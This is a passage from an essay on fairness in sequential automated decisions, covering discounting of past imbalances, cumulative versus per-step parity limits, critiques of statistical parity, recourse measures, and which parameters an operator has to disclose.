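This dispute is about persons and applies only partly to groups. The whole-lives view can set good years against bad ones because the same person lives through both. This is true of the lecturers and of Alice and Bob, but not of the lender's applicants. A decision stream also lacks the natural beginning that a life has. It starts when a company installs its software, so cumulative parity still has the problem of arbitrary periods. The objection to the whole-lives view applies to groups more easily. Someone who thinks inequality at each moment is bad in itself would say that the lender's two 20-point gaps add up rather than cancel out.

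### Should old imbalances fade?

Past discounting looks like a sensible compromise. If Kumar and Yeoh's allocator discounts the past by a factor of 0.9 per round, Bob receives five items in a row when he joins Alice, instead of ten. The lender would also have less to make up for. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply each week, so that each period lasts ten weeks, and the weekly factor is 0.9. A 7-point advantage for women in the second period would then bring the discounted gap to zero, compared with 20 points under full memory.

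Kumar and Yeoh defend discounting partly by citing psychological research in which people think about distant events more abstractly, give them less weight, and become more willing to forgive as time passes. Torres and colleagues likewise appeal to a tendency to give recent events more weight. These tendencies explain why a discounted measure may seem natural to the people it affects, but that doesn't settle whether they are right to care less about an old wrong.

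The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued that the passage of time alone does not end an injustice. Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, imagines several groups on a plain, each with its own waterhole. One group forces its way into another's, which is unjust because there is enough water for everyone. Then a drought dries up all the other waterholes nearby. The intruders are now entitled to a share, since justice requires the owners to share with anyone who would otherwise go without. The injustice has ended because circumstances changed. Waldron treats compensation for the original intrusion as a further question.

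Waldron was writing about land taken from indigenous peoples, but the argument is also a good test of the lender's case. If the women it refused have since found equally good loans elsewhere, there is less left to repair, but if they haven't, ten more weeks make no difference to what is left. Yet with a weekly factor of 0.9, ten weeks of equal treatment would reduce the discounted gap from 20 points to about 5, although none of those women had received anything. Likewise, Torres and colleagues calculate that if both lecturers teach equal loads from now on, a discount factor of 0.5 per semester brings their fairness score to 0.99 out of 1 within five semesters, even though the lecturer who taught five extra courses never gets a lighter semester.

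Discounting can even reverse which party seems to be owed something. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9 applied to the vaccine deliveries, country A's 40,000 doses count as 30,780 at the end of the fourth month and country B's as 38,000, because B's arrived more recently. A planner who relied on these figures would send the next shipment to A, even though A had already gone first.

A supporter of discounting can answer that no operator can follow every refused applicant's circumstances, and that giving decisions steadily less weight as they age is a workable approximation. Old decisions are also weaker evidence of how the current model behaves, which is a good reason to discount them when the aim is to detect a problem. When the aim is to repair one, the argument about following applicants is rather weak, because an operator could often ask the people it refused.

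### A limit now and a target for later

*Energy Shields for Fairness* combines a loose running target with a strict limit target, which avoids demanding exact parity from a short record. However, both targets apply to the record since the start, so they don't protect people who apply in a particular week. If the running target allowed a cumulative gap of 20 points, the compensating lender could meet it throughout and finish with no cumulative gap, even though its approval rates for men and women differed by 20 points in the second period.

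An operator who wants that protection has to cap the gap within each step as well. The cap determines how long the compensation takes:

| Largest advantage for women in any step | Further applicants per group until the cumulative gap is zero |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 1,000 |
| 10 points | 2,000 |
| 5 points | 4,000 |
| 2 points | 10,000 |

In every row, women receive 200 more loans than men after the first period. A lower cap spreads the burden over more men, so each man's chances fall by less, but the benefit still doesn't go specifically to the women whom the lender refused.

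Hu and Zhang's pairing of a short-term and a long-term limit does better on this point. They argue that repairing past discrimination does not limit bias in today's decisions, and that equality today does not correct what past decisions did to the population. Their long-term limit concerns the effect of earlier decisions on people's present circumstances, such as their credit scores. People carry that effect into their next application, so the repair can reach the people harmed if they apply again. Unlike the cumulative gap, Hu and Zhang's approach also excludes differences that come only from outside causes and that a lender may legitimately consider.

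Critics can object to combining the measures because two tolerances are harder to justify than one. Hu and Zhang's constraints, for instance, both cap only the advantage of the unprotected group, so a model could favour the protected group by any amount without violating either, and someone has to decide whether that is intended. A supporter can reply that a single measure also strikes a balance between present and past applicants, but does so implicitly.

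### Whether parity is the wrong target

Each of these positions assumes that acceptance rates should be equal over some period. Whichever period is used, a critic of statistical parity would say that the lender's 60% and 40% may have been correct. Suppose that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay, in both periods, and that the lender can tell who they are. Then it refused no creditworthy woman in the first period. If it compensates in the second, it lends to at least 300 women who will default and turns away at least 100 men who would have repaid. If it instead gives each group 600 loans, at least 200 still go to women who will default. A default may also lower a borrower's credit score, so the extra loans could leave those women worse off.

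Its weak point is the assumption that the lender can observe who is qualified. The difference between 60% and 40% may also result from earlier refusals. Gohar and colleagues give an example from policing that Ensign and colleagues studied in 2018. When a police force sends more officers to a district, they record more incidents there, and the records then seem to justify sending more officers. A system that relies on such data can treat the effects of its past decisions as facts about people.

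Gohar and colleagues also survey measures of how hard it would be for a refused person to qualify. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and the lender accepts half of each, so statistical parity holds. Of the 50 refused men, 30 could qualify by raising their scores by 20 points or less, but only 10 of the 50 refused women could. *Equal improvability* compares those shares, 60% and 20%, and so detects a disadvantage that doesn't appear in the acceptance rates. *Equal recourse* compares the average improvement that refused men and refused women need. The average is sensitive to extreme cases. If 49 refused women need 20 points each and one needs 500, the average is almost 30.

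These measures come closer to what matters for a refused applicant's future, but they require a judgement about how much effort is reasonable and which improvements are possible. They also leave open which period to measure. An auditor could compute equal improvability, like equal opportunity, for one week or for the whole record, and the two results could conflict. An auditor can compute statistical parity without information about the future, so it is useful as a warning sign even for someone who rejects it as a target.

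### What an operator has to state

A claim that a system satisfies parity means little until the operator has stated several choices, including which groups to compare. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply for loans, and the lender accepts 40, 60, 60 and 40 of them, respectively. The acceptance rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, but only 40% for Black women.

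The cumulative gap can depend on when the record starts. The compensating lender has a cumulative gap of zero after two periods, but if its record began with the second period, perhaps because it had installed a new model, the gap would be 20 points against men. An operator should therefore state the starting date and the length of any burn-in period.

Memory is easier to understand as a length of time than as a discount factor, and Kumar and Yeoh give a rule for converting between the two. For example, an operator who wants 90% of the weight to fall on the last 52 weeks would use a weekly factor of about 0.957, which halves the weight of a decision after about 16 weeks.

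To set the tolerance, the operator needs to give the largest acceptable gap within a step and over the record, and say whether the limits apply in both directions. The limits can differ between groups. In a pricing example from Salem and colleagues, adults may pay up to $5 more than young customers, but young customers may never pay more than adults. Where the law permits it, a regulator could similarly allow a lender to favour a previously disadvantaged group by a few points and forbid any gap the other way.

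Someone also needs the authority to make these choices. Alamdari and colleagues describe the definition of fairness as a design choice with normative and political implications, so technical skill doesn't by itself qualify an operator to make it. Dwork and colleagues, whom Gupta and Kamble quote, expected a regulator to impose the standard of similarity or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. The same arrangement would suit the starting date, the memory and the tolerance, because an operator that picks them privately after seeing the results can usually find a combination that lets it pass.
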